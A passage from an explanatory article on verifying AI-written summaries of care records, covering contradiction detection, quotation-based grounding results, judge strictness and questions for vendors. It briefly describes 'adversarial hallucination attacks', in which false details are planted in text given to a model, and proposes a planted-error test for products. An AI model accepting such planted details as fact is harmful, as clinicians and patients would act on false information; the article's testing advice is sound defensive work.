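The "contradicted" verdict requires software that finds conflicting entries. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) used a method that would suit this in *Contradictions in Context*. Their software picks out pairs of sentences with similar meanings, and a second model estimates how likely each pair is to conflict. They applied it to summaries of medical research published between 1975 and 2025. On patient records, the software would also have to compare dates, since "walks with a frame" and "needs two people to stand" can both be true of the same woman three months apart.

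The researchers also tested how conflicting sources affect answers. Five openly available models used five research summaries at a time to answer standard questions about medicines. The researchers chose either the summaries that best matched the question, those that conflicted most with the others, or those that conflicted least. They measured how many words the answers shared with official Australian leaflets.

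Average overlap was 0.131 with the best matches and 0.114 with the most contradictory summaries, a fall of 12.6%, although the paper's text gives 18.2%. But overlap also fell to 0.118 with the least contradictory summaries, so most of the decline may have come from using poorer matches. Shared words are also a crude measure, because an answer can use the leaflet's words and still get the dose wrong. The study is a reason to test how a product handles conflicting entries, but its models were small by today's standards, so it provides little evidence of how well current models handle them.

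Exact quotation is more promising. If the AI has to quote the entry behind each claim, ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words are in the record, and the reader can judge whether they support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 invented clinical questions this way, using four American treatment guidelines. A judge model, which agreed closely with two human annotators, decided whether the quotations covered the whole claim. The table shows four of the models.

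| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully covered | Claims fully covered after a search of the text the model had read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's claims had a genuine quotation, but most of those quotations supported only part of the claim. For example, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but the sentence it quoted recommended aspirin without a starting week. The last column shows that the missing support was usually in the text the model had read. Telling models to quote evidence for every point of a claim improved the results for most of them. Models may do worse with nurses' shorthand than with carefully edited guidelines.

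A quotation would help Mrs Alder's doctor with some claims more than others. The doctor would see five ticks with the same entry time next to "staff turned her every two hours" and might well become suspicious. But the quotation for "allergic to penicillin" would be a plain sentence from a letter, which looks the same whether it is true or false. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully supported claim can still be clinically wrong.

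A separate question is whether models notice false statements in the notes they receive. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Omar and colleagues whose title describes language models as "highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support". In such an attack, someone plants a false detail in the text given to the model.

A care provider can run its own test on copies of 60 old records, with one false statement planted in each. In 20 of them, the statement should conflict with a measurement elsewhere in the record, such as a weight. In another 20, a later note should correct it. In the last 20, nothing in the record should contradict it. A good product will mark most of the first 40 statements as contradicted. It can't be expected to detect that the last 20 are false, but it fails if it labels them well established. It should mark them as "documented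 once" and show the recorded author of each.

### Objections

Staff may reasonably complain that this gives them more to read. Suppose a summary has 20 claims and each label takes three seconds to read. That adds a minute per resident, or half an hour at a handover for 30 residents, and staff who see a label on every line will probably stop reading the labels. If the software shows only the four labels per resident that call for action, the extra time per handover falls to six minutes. The rest can stay hidden until somebody clicks on a claim. A manager should time a few real handovers before deciding how much to show.

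Another worry is that a checker allowed to question the record will start guessing, which grounding checks were meant to prevent. Some evidence supports this worry. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges on notes that a model had written from 100 consultations. The strict judge, which accepted only what people had explicitly said, flagged 35.2% of claims as invented. The other, which could accept reasonable medical inferences, flagged 9.1%. Human reviewers flagged 10.4%.

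The researchers, who work for the medical software company Augnito, conclude that strict judges penalise good clinical reasoning. That seems reasonable for draft notes, which a clinician should read before signing. But the lenient judge and the humans may have flagged different claims, even though their overall rates were similar. The lenient judge could also accept "in no acute distress" because the patient's vital signs were normal. Such stock phrases are often unreliable in care records, and a checker that accepts them based on general knowledge would make the problem worse.

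The checker should be able to question a claim but never replace it. It should return "contradicted" only if it can quote the conflicting entry. If it infers that something is likely but finds no entry about it, it should return "not addressed" and show the guess separately, marked as the AI's. This is consistent with British guidance. According to Stevens & Bolton's *ICO issues updated guidance on AI and data protection*, an organisation's records should make clear when an AI output is a statistically informed guess and not a fact.

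Graded verdicts would mostly give the reader back information that the notes already contained. This helps answer a more fundamental objection, that it seems unfair to demand more of an AI than of clinicians, who have always worked from these notes, errors included. The objection is largely right for everyday purposes, since nobody expects a doctor to verify every line of a discharge letter. But a doctor who opens the notes can see that an entry is four months old, or that it comes from a colleague who copies everything. The doctors in Copenhagen changed their plans when they learned how a finding had come about. A summary removes those clues and states every claim in the same confident tone.

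### What to use, and what to ask the vendor

Someone who uses an AI to find an old letter or to remind herself when a resident moved in needs only an ordinary grounding check and a link to the entry. She will notice most mistakes quickly, and they will do little harm. For handovers and care plans, the software should show contradictions and name the author of each opinion, because colleagues will act on the summary without opening the notes.

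Prescribing, child protection, funding decisions and court reports need the full procedure. The person making the decision should pick out the two or three claims the decision depends on and confirm them outside the record, even if the check has marked them as reliable. For example, a funding panel about to refuse a woman help with meals because she "can cook" might send somebody to watch her make lunch.

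Before buying, an organisation should ask the vendor to state in writing:

1. whether the check searches the whole record or only the passages that the AI used
2. how it treats copied text, corrected entries and notes that an AI drafted
3. whether the judge may accept medical inferences, and how the user can recognise them
4. how often its quotations cover the whole claim, measured on patient records
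5. how it performed on records with planted errors, including errors that nothing else in the record contradicted
6. what the product's accuracy figure compares the AI's output with

A vendor who answers the last question honestly will usually have to write something like "94% of claims agreed with the record, and we did not test whether the record was right".
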